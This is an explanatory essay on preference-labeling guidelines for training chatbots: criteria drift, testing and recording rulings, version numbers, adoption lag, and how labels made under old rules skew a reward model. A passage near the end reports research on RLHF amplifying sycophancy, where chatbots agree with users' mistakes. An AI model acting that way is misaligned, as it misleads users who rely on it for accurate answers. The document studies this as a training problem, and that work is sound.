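Preference labeling often mixes the two approaches, with a policy for safety and personal judgment for tone. This can work if labelers know when to use each. The instruction "use your judgment" appears 19 times in Google's guidelines for people who rate search results, according to *How to Write Data Labeling/Annotation Guidelines* (Yan, 2023).

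### Criteria that form while people judge

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found that the policy or opinion may not exist before anyone opens the first pair, though both views make it easy to assume that it does. They observed nine practitioners who build products with language models. The starting task was to judge how well GPT-3.5 had picked out well-known people and organizations from 100 tweets. Participants thought aloud as they worked, and had up to 40 minutes to choose criteria, mark outputs as good or bad, and check whether automatic tests matched their marks.

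The participants' criteria changed as they graded outputs, which the researchers call criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants began by failing any output that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to pass those in which most of the items were proper nouns. One of these two twice marked an output as bad just to stay consistent with earlier marks. A labeler who does this will look reliable on hidden repeats even though they no longer believe in the rule.

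Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because participants kept adapting them to whatever the model produced. They compare this to courts, where new cases keep testing the law. The study was too small and short to establish that the criteria would never settle. Most participants were also judging a task the researchers had written, so their criteria may have changed partly because they were working out what the researchers wanted. A person who has run a labeling policy for a year might change their mind less often.

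Research on labeling had found something similar a decade earlier. *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues, 2014) used the term "concept evolution" for changes in a person's idea of a category as they label. *Better Machine Learning Through Data* (Amershi, 2016) reports that nine machine learning experts labeled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart, and were consistent 81.7% of the time on average. Six of them changed labels in one direction more than the other, by more than chance would explain, so they had probably changed their criteria as well as made mistakes.

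Kulesza and colleagues tested a remedy that let people sort items into named groups within "yes" and "no" and move a whole group later. People who worked this way revised more labels and were more consistent. *Machine Teaching* (2017) gives the example of someone who labels web pages about gardening, includes botanical gardens at first, and later decides to exclude them. If those pages already have their own group, that person can move the group to "no" without relabeling each page. A lab that tags health questions by type could likewise decide on the doctor rule separately for each type.

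Later judgments may also be better. Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026), in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, had 25 people annotate dialogues in which someone tries to influence a teenager. Each annotated 30 dialogues, then about 175 others, then the first 30 again. The second time, psychologists and communication experts listed an average of 3.27 possible consequences of giving in, up from 2.28. Parents, teachers and teenagers hardly changed (2.45 to 2.51). The researchers interpret the extra detail as growing competence, though they had no correct answers to check it against and had held a question session after the first round.

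Standards can also rise without anyone learning a rule. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) reports that for 17 of 18 models that had not changed, people voted more often over time that both answers were bad. So when labelers judge differently in week ten than in week one, the lab can't assume that the week-one judgments were right.

### A procedure for testing one rule

In a prescriptive project, a working rule should be judged by whether the lab would choose the labels it produces. The person to ask is the policy owner, meaning whoever at the lab has authority over the relevant part of the guidelines.

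1. Collect pairs that the rule decides, so that following it changes which answer wins.
2. Have the policy owner pick a winner in each pair without seeing the labels or hearing the suspected rule.
3. Group the pairs by kind of case, and look for a narrower rule that fits the owner's choices.
4. If the narrower rule came from those choices, test it on new pairs.
5. Adopt the rule, reject it or leave the matter to judgment, and tell both labelers and quality reviewers.

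The choice of pairs matters most. As when testing labelers, the answer with the doctor line should be worse in some other way. Otherwise, the owner may pick it for its other merits. Mixing in unrelated pairs makes the pattern harder for the owner to spot.

Showing a rule's owner specific cases works better than asking whether the rule sounds right. *Agile Deliberation* (2025) examined 20 definitions that professional content moderators had written for categories of images. The moderators usually started with a broad definition and then looked for borderline images, which exposed gaps that they had trouble finding by reasoning in the abstract.

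Owners are inconsistent too. In *Consistency is Key* (2025), annotators contradicted themselves about 25% of the time across four language tasks. If random slips led an owner to reverse a quarter of their choices between two passes, about 15% of the choices in each pass would be slips. A rule that perfectly captured the owner's view would then match only about 85% of their choices. The lab can estimate the highest match rate it can realistically expect by having the owner judge some pairs again a week later. If two people share responsibility for the policy, both should judge the sample separately, since a disagreement between them means the lab has no policy on that point yet.

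After the blind round, the owner should read the labelers' reasons and may change their mind. Otherwise the owner's first reaction becomes the policy, even though a former nurse on the labeling team may know more about warning signs than the owner.

In a descriptive project, the lab should ask whether labelers judged this way before anyone told them to. If they didn't, it should withdraw the message. The owner's opinion should not affect this decision.

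### The doctor rule, decided by kind of question

Suppose the lab wants labelers to follow its policy on health questions. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the investigator samples 30 pairs about warning symptoms such as chest pain and 30 about minor ailments such as paper cuts. The investigator plans this split in advance because "prefer a doctor only if there is danger" was already a candidate rule. The investigator also adds 20 pairs about mild symptoms that have lasted several days, like the three-day headache. In every pair, the answer with the doctor line gives worse advice in the rest of its text.

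| Kind of question | Owner picks the doctor line | 95% confidence interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning symptoms | 28 of 30 | 79% to 98% | Adopt the rule |
| Minor ailments | 3 of 30 | 3% to 26% | Withdraw the rule |
| Mild but lasting symptoms | 11 of 20 | 34% to 74% | Leave to judgment |

Across the first two rows, the owner agrees with the rule in 31 of 60 pairs, or 52%. The owner had a firm opinion in each row, but a lab that looked only at the combined average would conclude that they had none.

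Because of the exceptions, the ruling should be worded to depend on the symptoms the user describes, not on the name of the complaint. In the two warning-symptom pairs where the owner rejected the doctor line, the user had written that an ambulance was on its way. In the three minor-ailment pairs where the owner chose it, a small cut had become hot and swollen.

For the lasting symptoms, the owner judges the same 20 pairs again a week later and changes 7 choices, so a rule would imply more certainty than the lab has. The lab still has to announce that it is leaving the matter open, because the team lead's message remains in the chat. Reviewers also have to stop marking labelers down for either choice, or labelers will learn a rule from their scores anyway.

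OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a similar process in practice. More than 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked four answers to each of several prompts. A language model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Researchers and an automated system separately turned the disagreements into proposed changes. After internal review, OpenAI adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside.

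OpenAI distinguished changes of principle from clarifications, where the existing principles already supported what people wanted but the text was unclear. By that test, the doctor rule is a clarification for chest pain but a change of principle for paper cuts, and a team lead shouldn't be able to change a principle. OpenAI's reviewers also considered risks that no single prompt would reveal, such as mass manipulation. Similarly, a policy owner who judges one pair at a time might not notice that users who are always told to see a doctor may stop taking the advice seriously.

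The weak point of OpenAI's process was the model that stood in for the policy. Developers had trained it on data related to human preferences, and it had to interpret a document that OpenAI calls underspecified. Some of the 20% disagreement may therefore reflect the model's reading rather than the policy. OpenAI also did not check the final proposals with the people whose rankings had prompted them.

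### What each added rule costs

If a lab adopted every rule that passes this test, its guidelines would soon be too long to use. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 experts at six companies and four research institutes about labeling the camera and sensor data used to train driver-assistance systems and self-driving cars. A perception expert at a data annotation company complained that "annotators should not have to read 140 pages to understand the guidelines". The same expert said that the company frequently revised its clients' guidelines to make them more efficient. When a client's guidelines are that long, labelers may therefore end up following a shorter version written by the annotation company.

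Cutting the guidelines back can make them too vague. Other experts described guidelines that told annotators to mark "relevant" pedestrians without defining the word, and annotators interpreted it differently. Saeeda and colleagues list both vague and overcomplicated instructions as causes of inconsistent labels. Their evidence comes from experts' recollections, not from error rates for guidelines of different lengths, so a lab can't use it to decide how many pages are too many. One expert also pointed out that nobody can write explicit guidelines for situations nobody has foreseen. Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017) wrote in *Revolt* that comprehensive guidelines are often prohibitive to create, even for concepts that seem simple.

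A rough estimate of how many labels a rule would change helps in deciding whether to include it. Suppose warning symptoms account for 30% of doctor-line pairs, or 6% of all pairs, and labelers without the rule pick the doctor line half the time. A rule that raised this to the owner's rate of 93% would change about 2.6% of all labels. An exception for users who already have an ambulance coming would apply to about 0.4% of pairs, and most labelers would probably work it out for themselves.

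A rule that labelers can't apply consistently takes up attention and gains little. Rair, Goupil and colleagues developed a way to test for this problem before a project commits to its labels, in *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026). Experts had written nine yes-or-no criteria for finding persuasive claims in business documents. Five language models applied each criterion to 4,699 sentences. For each criterion, the researchers took the sentences where at least one model answered yes and counted how often the models split three to two.

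Such splits made up 38% of these cases for "mandatory requirement" but only 23% for "perceived quality". "Mandatory" could mean required by law, by a contract or by the way a business operates, and the experts had not said which. Tighter wording would fix this. Of the sentences that fitted any category, 44.6% fitted more than one, although the task allowed only one. A rule about which category takes priority might solve that problem, but better definitions don't. A project that wants to capture different readings can leave the overlap alone.

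Five procurement experts then assigned categories to a sample of the sentences. They disagreed most often at the boundary where the models had found the most overlap. The experts did not apply the nine criteria individually, so the findings about wording rest mainly on the models.

A lab could run the same check on a draft of the doctor ruling with five labelers who haven't heard the discussion. If all five call chest pain a warning symptom but split three to two on dizziness, the owner can add dizziness to a list of symptoms, exclude it or leave it to judgment.

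### Rules, worked examples and stated purposes

The lab can write the same decision in several ways.

| Form | The decision about doctor lines | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | "If the user describes a warning symptom, prefer the answer that tells them to get medical help." | Labelers may interpret "warning symptom" differently |
| Worked examples | One pair about chest pain and one about a paper cut, each with the winner and the reason | Labelers have to decide which example a new case resembles |
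| Stated purpose | "Users in danger should learn that they need help. Everyone else should get the clearest advice." | Labelers may disagree about who is in danger |

Rules are the easiest form of guidance to check, but people can agree on a rule's wording and still want different things. All nine participants in the study by Shankar and colleagues had a criterion against hashtags. When a tweet contained "#Nike", one wanted the model to leave Nike out, while another wanted it to list Nike without the hash sign.

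In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2023) found that worked examples usually guided decisions better than general rules. They asked 35 members of three Reddit communities to decide which comments to remove, and 60 people from two demographic groups to rate how toxic posts were. Participants used written guidelines for some decisions, and for others they saw similar past cases with their outcomes and marked which ones applied. In four of the five groups, decisions based on past cases were 16 to 23 percentage points more accurate, measured against the answers the researchers treated as correct for that group.

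The improvement was significant only when the past cases were binding, meaning that the cases a participant marked determined the final decision. When participants reviewed the cases and then decided for themselves, no group improved significantly. Labelers are free to ignore a few examples at the end of a document, so such examples may help much less. Past cases can also preserve old mistakes. If the collection came from the affected team's labels, labelers would keep learning the half of the doctor rule that the lab has just withdrawn. Every team also needs the same collection, or the teams may diverge like the groups in the study by Lee and colleagues, which each built up their own precedents.

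A stated purpose helps with cases nobody listed. A labeler can infer from the purpose in the table that a user with an ambulance on the way doesn't need to hear about doctors again. One machine learning expert told Saeeda and colleagues that annotators often say they could do better work if they knew what the data was for. Yan also recommends that guidelines explain why the task matters. But it is hard to score work against a purpose, and people can use a purpose to justify many things, including the original doctor message.

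Developers can combine these forms. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a document that contains both background values and explicit rules, with a process for changing individual parts. For the doctor decision, a lab could state the purpose, give the rule for warning symptoms, and add the paper-cut pair to show where the rule doesn't apply. This takes less than a page, and the lab can issue it as a ruling with a date and a scope. Someone shortening the guidelines is most likely to drop the paper-cut example, and without it labelers could easily apply the rule to every health question again.

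## Recording clarifications and versioning the rules

A lab can lose track of even a carefully decided ruling. In 2017 Facebook wrote an exception to its policy on terrorists into its internal guidance for moderators. The exception dropped out of use the following year, and the company did not notice until 2021.

### The exception Facebook lost

*Öcalan's isolation* is a 2021 decision by the Oversight Board, the independent body that hears appeals against Facebook's moderation. Abdullah Öcalan is a founding member of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), an armed group that Turkey, the United States and the European Union classify as terrorist. Turkey has held him on the prison island of Imrali since 1999. Facebook removed posts that supported him or the PKK. In 2017, partly because of international concern about Turkey's treatment of him, Facebook wrote guidance that let users discuss the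 detention conditions of people they were not allowed to support.

A year later, Facebook switched to a new review system and, by its own account, "inadvertently" failed to transfer the guidance. It had not shared the guidance throughout its policy team either, so some of the people who set the rules would not have known it was missing. A copy remained in a training annex, where moderators were unlikely to find it during ordinary work.

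In January 2021 an Instagram user in the United States posted a picture of Öcalan and urged people to talk about ending his isolation. Facebook's software flagged the post, and a moderator removed it. A second moderator upheld the decision, but their agreement was not evidence that the removal was correct, since probably neither had seen the exception. The user appealed to the Board, and Facebook found the 2017 guidance while preparing its explanation. It restored the post in April.

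When the Board asked about other posts, Facebook said it was "not technically feasible" to count how many it had removed while the guidance was missing. Facebook kept no error rates for individual rules in this policy, or for exceptions that existed only in internal guidance. The Board also blamed the secrecy of the exception, because users can't complain that moderators have forgotten an exception the public has never seen. The Board added that the post should have stayed up even without the exception, since the user had only called for discussion, so the lost guidance explains only part of the mistake.

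The Board recommended that Facebook restore the guidance, remove the resulting errors from the data that trains its automated systems, and publish a list of any other policies it had lost. Facebook's parent company, Meta, replied in August 2021 in *Case regarding the support of Abdullah Ӧcalan, founder of the PKK*. It said the guidance would be fully in place within two weeks, almost four months after the company had restored the post. Meta agreed to look for other missing guidance but did not commit to publishing what it found.

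Meta declined to clean the training data. Moderators answer guiding questions about each post, and their answers help train the automated systems. Meta argued that the lost guidance was only a supplementary resource, not one of those questions, so its absence had not affected the systems. This argument is weak because Meta also wrote that such resources make moderators' decisions more accurate, and a moderator who wrongly decides that a post breaks the rules presumably answers the questions wrongly too. Clarifications affect preference labels in the same way. There may have been too few affected posts to matter, but Meta had no count to support that.

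### Moving rules to a new system

A lab runs the same risk whenever it changes its labeling software, switches vendors or rewrites its guidelines. Before the change, someone should list every rule in force, including those in FAQs, pinned messages and training slides. They should then move each rule to the new system, add it to the guidelines, or record it as cancelled and give the reason.

Besides checking that the files have arrived, the lab needs to have labelers judge a few test cases for each rule before and after the move. A file check alone would have missed Facebook's problem, because the guidance still existed in the annex. A handful of posts about prison conditions would have been enough to reveal it. Moderators who knew the exception would have left the posts up, while those on the new system would probably have taken some down.

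Universal Dependencies (2016), a project in which researchers annotate the grammar of sentences in many languages to a shared standard, handled a large change more openly. While version 2 of its guidelines was still a draft, the project told annotators not to implement anything yet and gave December 1, 2016 as the release date. Its *Executive summary of changes from v1 to v2* then gave them a checklist for the transition. The project also lost a Japanese collection from the version 2 releases because nobody converted it, but anyone can look up the loss in *UD Validation since release 2.5*, which lists the collection by name as obsolete.

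### From a question to a ruling

A lab could handle clarifications in six steps:

1. A labeler logs a question together with the pair that prompted it.
2. The policy owner for that part of the guidelines answers it.
3. If the answer would affect other pairs, the owner issues it as a ruling, with a number, a date and a scope.
4. Labelers and quality reviewers on every affected team confirm that they have read the ruling.
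5. The lab mixes test pairs into ordinary work to check whether labelers apply it.
6. At the next release of the guidelines, the owner either writes the ruling into the text or cancels it.

The log can be a spreadsheet. *Writing great instructions*, a guide by the labeling vendor Mercor, describes a "clarification tracker" as the arrangement Mercor sees most often. Labelers add questions directly or through a form, and leads from the vendor and the client discuss them and report back. Mercor warns against leaving every clarification in a Slack channel, because new people then struggle to catch up. The guide is a vendor's advice to clients and gives no figures on how many clients follow it or whether their labels improve.

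Discussion should stay separate from decisions, or labelers may treat a suggestion as a rule. Universal Dependencies' *UD Discussion* directs individual annotation questions to a public issue tracker and warns that its archive of past proposals does not have the status of guidelines. Several entries in the project's change history link to the debate behind them, so a newcomer can find the rule and the arguments for it.

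A yearly evaluation of software that searches for evidence in lawsuits offers a close precedent for the second step. The TREC Legal Track's *Interactive Task Guidelines* (2009) gave each topic one "topic authority", who acted as a senior lawyer and decided which documents were relevant. The same person answered the competing teams' questions, guided the assessors who judged samples of documents, and decided appeals. A labeling project that gave one person all three jobs would avoid the trouble in Phoenix, where a moderator could follow a team leader's answer and lose points with an auditor who had heard a different one. The TREC organizers also removed team names from appeals so that the authority could not favor any team, even by accident.

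*Overview of the TREC 2009 Legal Track* (Hedin, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2009) explains that the assessors' guidelines consisted largely of answers the authorities had given to teams. Those answers did not reach every team because the teams were competing, and the organizers had asked the authorities not to volunteer to one team what had come up only in talks with another. In their reflections for the TREC Legal Track, the seven authorities wrote that some appeals therefore ignored refinements that other teams had heard. Labeling teams that work for the same lab are not competing, so there is no reason to copy this restriction.

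The authorities found questions about specific documents easier to answer than questions about whole categories, which is a good reason to have labelers attach the pair when they ask a question. Their general impression, which they did not measure, was that teams with well-framed questions did considerably better, even if they spent less time asking.

When labelers and reviewers confirm a ruling, that shows only that they opened the message, so the lab still needs the test pairs.

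### What goes into a ruling

The table lists the fields of a ruling, filled in for the doctor rule with the policy owner's decisions from the invented example.

| Field | What to enter | Ruling 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Case | The pairs that raised the question | A chest-pain pair and a paper-cut pair; in each, only one answer tells the user to see a doctor |
| Question | The labeler's question, in general terms | Should an answer win because it tells the user to see a doctor? |
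| Answer | The decision and its purpose | Yes, if the user describes a warning symptom, because users in danger should learn that they need help. For minor ailments, prefer the more helpful answer. |
| Decider | A named person and their role | The owner of the health section |
| Date | When the owner issued it and when it takes effect | Issued on day 48, in force from day 50 |
| Scope | The tasks, teams and kinds of case it covers | Health questions, all three teams. Mild symptoms that have lasted several days stay a matter of judgment. |
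| Clause interpreted | The passage of the guidelines it explains | "Prefer the more helpful answer unless it is unsafe" |
| Rulings replaced | Earlier rulings or messages it overrides | No earlier ruling; withdraws the team lead's chat message of day 15 |
| Expiry | The date by which the owner must absorb, renew or cancel it | The next release, or day 90 at the latest |

If nobody can name a clause that the ruling interprets, the ruling is probably new policy, and the owner should decide on it as new policy. The scope field helps prevent the kind of overreach that followed Facebook's answer about XXXTentacion.

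The US tax agency, the IRS (2021), cautions its staff against applying a published ruling to another case unless the facts are substantially the same. It also publishes every ruling that revokes or modifies an earlier published one. If a labeling project's log doesn't show which rulings have been revoked or modified, a labeler who searches it could find two contradictory rulings and follow the older one.

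An expiry date keeps rulings from piling up outside the guidelines, where they can be lost, but a ruling can also be lost when it expires. If ruling 12 lapsed on day 90, labelers would no longer have to prefer the answer that tells a user with chest pain to get help. It is safer to treat the date as a deadline for the owner and keep the ruling in force until the owner acts.

Even a short record of rule changes can be useful. In *PrionNER*, Dao, Ly and colleagues (2026) had two annotators mark medical terms in 317 abstracts about prion diseases, a group of fatal brain disorders. They published a table comparing seven early practices with the final rules. For example, annotators did not label "brain" as an anatomical location or "death" as a complication at first, but later they labeled both. The table lets anyone who uses the dataset see which distinctions caused trouble.

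The table doesn't show when each decision was made or who made it, though, and its first column combines "first guideline" with "early practice", so a reader can't tell whether the document changed or the annotators had been doing something it never required. The researchers also didn't keep a separate, unaltered copy of each annotator's training labels, so they did not compare how the two annotators used labels in that part of the data. They updated the training labels to match the final decisions, which made the dataset more consistent but removed evidence of the earlier rules. Saving a copy before each round of changes would have preserved that evidence.

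### What each label should carry

Each label should be stored with the version of the guidelines, the numbers of the rulings in force for that task, the labeler's team, and the date. Labeling software can add these details automatically, so labelers have nothing extra to fill in. A label that the affected team made on day 53 would be tagged "version 1.0.0, ruling 12, team A, day 53".

With this information, the lab can use one search to find every health label from before ruling 12. Facebook had no comparable way to find the decisions its missing guidance would have changed. Mercor also recommends linking each task to the version of the instructions it followed. Without that link, a developer may train on data that follows an abandoned policy, or a reviewer may penalize someone for work that was correct at the time.

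Team and date matter because the other two fields, the version and the list of rulings, cover only recorded rules. The doctor message changed neither, so labels from day 14 and day 16 would both carry "version 1.0.0". An investigator could find the jump only by comparing teams and dates.

### Version numbers that show what changed

A version number is most useful if it tells people whether older labels still fit the rules. For any pair, the guidelines either determine a winner or leave the matter open. A three-part number can record how a new release changes those verdicts:

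| Change | Effect on verdicts | New number after 1.0.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Wording change | Every verdict stays the same, and open cases stay open | 1.0.1 |
| Addition | Some open cases get a verdict, and all existing verdicts stand | 1.1.0 |
| Reversal | At least one existing verdict changes or becomes open | 2.0.0 |

Withdrawing a rule counts as a reversal even if nothing replaces it, because labels that broke the rule are no longer errors. Only a reversal can make a label wrong when it followed the old guidelines. An addition settles cases the old guidelines left open, so older labels in those cases may disagree with the new rule, but the people who made them broke no rule.

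Editors sometimes misjudge the effects of their own changes. If an editor changes "tells the user to see a doctor" to "tells the user to get medical advice" just to tidy the wording, an answer that sends the user to a pharmacist now qualifies, and some verdicts change. To catch this, the lab can keep a bank of pairs with agreed verdicts, including some agreed to be open, and have two people apply the draft to them without knowing what the editor intended. If a settled verdict changes, the release is a reversal. The bank can't cover every pair, so the lab should add to it with each ruling.

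Universal Dependencies' *Guidelines Changes* uses similar categories. The project calls a change an "amendment" if it negates an earlier policy and a "clarification" if it resolves an important ambiguity without negating one. A third category covers changes to the project's automatic checks. The history lists 16 changes from December 2021 to August 2025, including seven amendments, eight clarifications and one change that affects only the checks. Each entry includes the month of the decision and the release in which it took effect. The project leaves out many minor clarifications.

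Universal Dependencies has kept the name "version 2" throughout, as the phrase "with subsequent revisions" in its *UD Guidelines* (2016) indicates. Someone who knows only that a dataset follows version 2 needs the release number to tell which of the seven amendments it reflects. Under the three-part scheme, an amendment would change the first digit, but the seven amendments need not produce seven new major versions, because the project issued them in two releases, 2.10 and 2.12.

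In *Changing Guidelines*, a post for the annotation software company Argilla, Elvira Astoreca (2024) recommends publishing updates on a fixed day of the week and keeping a dated changelog. Labelers then know when to look for changes, and analysts know where in the data to expect them. But if updates come out on Mondays and labelers are always more careless on Mondays, the updates will seem to have made their work worse, so analysts should compare each Monday with earlier Mondays.

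Ruling 12 is an addition to the written guidelines, because it settles an open question about chest pain and only restates the existing rule for paper cuts, so it can go into release 1.1.0. For the affected team, however, the part about paper cuts reverses five weeks of choosing the doctor line. These labelers need retraining, even though the version number indicates only an addition, and their labels from those weeks need separate treatment, which the next section covers.

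### The version issued and the version applied

Labelers don't all start applying a ruling on the day it takes effect. Each label is stamped with the version of the rules the lab had issued, but the labeler may still be applying an older one. The adoption lag is the time between a ruling taking effect and a labeler starting to apply it.

Meta says it trains moderators over a two-week period before it publishes a policy change and starts enforcing it. Because training takes time, a ruling should have both an issue date and an effective date, though training doesn't guarantee that everyone will be ready by then.

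To measure the lag, the lab follows labelers' choices on test pairs that the ruling decides. If $p_0$ is the rate at which a team chose the doctor line before the ruling, $p_1$ is the rate expected under the ruling, and $p(t)$ is the rate on day $t$, the share of the change that has taken place is

$$a(t) = \frac{p_0 - p(t)}{p_0 - p_1}$$

In the example, the test pairs are about minor ailments, and the answer with the doctor line is less helpful. The affected team chose that answer 92% of the time before the ruling. The other teams, which never followed the doctor rule for such questions, choose it 15% of the time, so 15% is a reasonable target. Every labeler has confirmed the ruling by day 50. The daily figures below are invented.

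| Days | Affected team picks the doctor line | Share of the change completed |
|---|---|---|
| 50–51 | 80% | 16% |
| 52–53 | 64% | 36% |
| 54–55 | 45% | 61% |
| 56–57 | 30% | 81% |
| 58–59 | 20% | 94% |
| 60–61 | 15% | 100% |

The team has made more than half of the change by days 54–55 and more than 90% of it by days 58–59. If it labels the same number of such pairs each day, the gradual change produces about 4.3 days' worth of labels that were made under the old rule but carry ruling 12.

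These dates are approximate. With 50 independent judgments in a two-day window, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the lab should report the lag as a range of days. The target rate also has to come from outside the team. If the lab used the rate the team settled at, a team that stopped at 40% would seem to have fully adopted the ruling.

An average of 45% could mean that every labeler is wavering, or that about half have switched and the rest have not. Results for individual labelers show which is true. In the second case, the lab can talk to the people who haven't switched and set aside only their labels.

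One ruling can also have more than one lag. For warning symptoms, the affected team already chooses the doctor line, while the other two teams choose it about 50% of the time and have to reach the owner's 93%. The lab should measure those two teams' lag separately, since a team that drops a rule quickly may learn one more slowly.

Some data is never updated to follow the current rules. In Universal Dependencies, a collection that passed all the required tests when it was last released can stay in later releases until the next major version of the guidelines, without having to pass most newer tests. Maintainers may fix the newly found errors gradually, but they must not let a type of error return once they have eliminated it. Because the new tests mostly check guidelines that were already in force, a release can contain data that breaks rules older than the release. Universal Dependencies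 labels such collections "legacy", so users can identify them.

A written rule may also go unenforced. In May 2021, Universal Dependencies barred annotators from placing one "flat" expression, such as a name with no internal grammar, inside another. The project lifted the ban in December 2022 and noted that it had never enforced the rule. The guidelines alone therefore can't show whether annotators followed the rule when they made the labels from those 19 months.

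### Cost, delay and unasked questions

Recording clarifications takes time, though most questions need little of it. Suppose 60 full-time labelers ask 40 questions a week. If 30 are repeats that a coordinator answers with a link in two minutes each, and the other ten each take the policy owner half an hour, answering them all takes six hours. If three of the ten answers become rulings, and every labeler spends two minutes reading each one, the reading takes another six hours. The total of 12 hours is 0.5% of the 2,400 hours the labelers work that week.

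These figures are invented, but they show that circulating a ruling can take as much time as deciding it. Sending it only to the people who judge that kind of case saves most of the reading time. For an answer that affects a single pair, a line in the log is enough.

Delay is harder to avoid, and labelers will ask a colleague if the official route is slow. One solution is to let team leads give provisional answers, which go into the log at once and lapse after, say, three days unless the owner confirms them. Labelers can set aside pairs that seem too important to guess on. If the doctor message had been a provisional answer, it would have lapsed on day 18, and the owner would have had a reason to look at it before then. Some labelers might still have followed it out of habit, so the lab should announce when an answer lapses.

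The IRS makes a similar trade-off between speed and authority. It uses FAQs to explain new tax laws quickly, but its staff may not use them as precedents unless they also appear in the agency's official bulletin. In October 2021, the IRS began dating its significant FAQs on new legislation and keeping earlier versions online. A taxpayer who reasonably relied on an FAQ in good faith avoids a negligence penalty if the FAQ turns out to be wrong, but still owes the tax. A lab could likewise correct a label without lowering the score of a labeler who followed an answer that was in the log at the time. Labelers would then have a reason to prefer logged answers to private ones.

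The log may also discourage questions, because it records who didn't understand the guidelines. People ask less than they could even without that worry. Teams in the TREC Legal Track could consult a topic authority for up to ten hours per topic, or 14 hours for one difficult topic. According to Hedin and colleagues, they used less than half of that time for 20 of the 24 sets of results they submitted. Some authorities suggested requiring a minimum amount of contact. These teams are only loosely comparable to paid labelers, since some were testing a single search technique and had less need to settle every doubtful case.

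Labelers could keep asking in the chat room while a coordinator copies each question and answer into the log without the labeler's name. Paying for the time that questions take also helps, as does leaving the number of questions out of performance reviews. The lab can then track questions per thousand pairs. If this rate falls after the log opens while labelers still disagree about the same kinds of pairs, they have probably started guessing or moved to private messages, and a few interviews should show which.

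## Deciding what to do with labels made under earlier rules

A ruling changes how labelers judge new pairs but not the labels a lab has already stored. Unless someone changes or removes the old labels, the next reward model will train on them along with the new ones, even though some contradict the ruling.

In a simpler version of the doctor example, all three teams ignore the team lead's message at first. Later the lab adopts the rule in full, and every team switches to it on the same day. When training starts, the lab has 100,000 labels, 60% of them made before the switch. As in the original example, one pair in five has the doctor line in only one of its answers.

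### What a reward model learns from the mixture

Labelers chose the doctor line in 50% of the affected pairs before the switch and 95% after it. The reward model receives no dates, so it fits the average:

$$0.6 \times 0.50 + 0.4 \times 0.95 = 0.68$$

In the Bradley-Terry formula, a 68% win rate corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.68/0.32), or 0.75, which is the bonus an answer gets for containing the doctor line. The old labels alone would give a bonus of 0, and the new labels alone would give 2.94.

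The new labels are 40% of the data but produce only about a quarter of the bonus they would produce on their own. Log odds rise steeply as a win rate approaches 100%, so a few contrary labels reduce the bonus. Even if only 10% of the labels were old, they would reduce it to 2.25.

### From the bonus to the chatbot's answers

During reinforcement learning, the chatbot gains reward but pays a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the starting model. For a fixed reward model, the best possible trade-off has an exact solution:

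$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Each answer's starting probability π₀ grows by a factor that depends on its score, and Z(x) rescales the results so that they add up to 1. To see why this is the best solution, solve the formula for r and put the result into the training objective. On average over the chatbot's answers, the objective becomes

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

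The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise, so the chatbot does best when π equals π*.

For two answers that differ only in the doctor line, Z(x) cancels, and training multiplies the odds of including the line by $e^{b/\beta}$, where b is the bonus. Suppose β is 0.5 and the starting model includes the line in 20% of its answers (odds of 0.25). Training on the mixed labels multiplies those odds by about 4.5, which raises the share to 53%. Training on the new labels alone multiplies them by 361, which raises the share to 99%.

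| Old labels among affected pairs | Win rate of the doctor line | Bonus | Answers with the line after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 0 | 20% |
| 60% | 68% | 0.75 | 53% |
| 30% | 81.5% | 1.48 | 83% |
| 10% | 90.5% | 2.25 | 96% |
| 0% | 95% | 2.94 | 99% |

Nobody at the lab ever asked for a chatbot that mentions a doctor in about half of its answers.

The result depends heavily on β. When β is 1, the share is 35% under the mixed labels and 83% under the new ones. When β is 0.1, both shares are above 99%, so a weak penalty can hide the problem, but only because the old labels were neutral. If labelers had originally chosen the doctor line 10% of the time, the mixed win rate would be 44%, and the share would fall to about 2% under the same weak penalty.

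These figures assume that the reward model fits the win rates exactly and can't infer a pair's age from its content. They also assume that answers with and without the line have the same spread of scores apart from the bonus, and that training reaches the exact optimum. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia use the same solution in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), with similar simplifying assumptions (their β is the inverse of the one above). They also show that a few answers with extreme scores can reverse the direction of the change under strong optimization. The percentages are therefore better as a guide to direction and rough size than as forecasts.

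Some experimental evidence supports the direction. Shapira and colleagues studied sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's mistake. For each question, they generated 64 answers that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. The researchers then had a chatbot write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. On the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher, sycophancy increased with the number of answers to choose from, and on the others it decreased. This tests how scores affect behavior, while the claim that biased labels produce biased scores rests on the researchers' mathematics.

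### Random errors average out, but old rules don't

A lab can reasonably hope that a large dataset will make up for random labeling errors, but not for labels made under an old rule. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the predicted pattern still appeared after noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels, though the researchers suspect it takes more data to emerge cleanly. Random errors point in both directions, whereas the old labels in the doctor example all pull the bonus toward zero. Ten times as many labels in the same proportions would still give 0.75.

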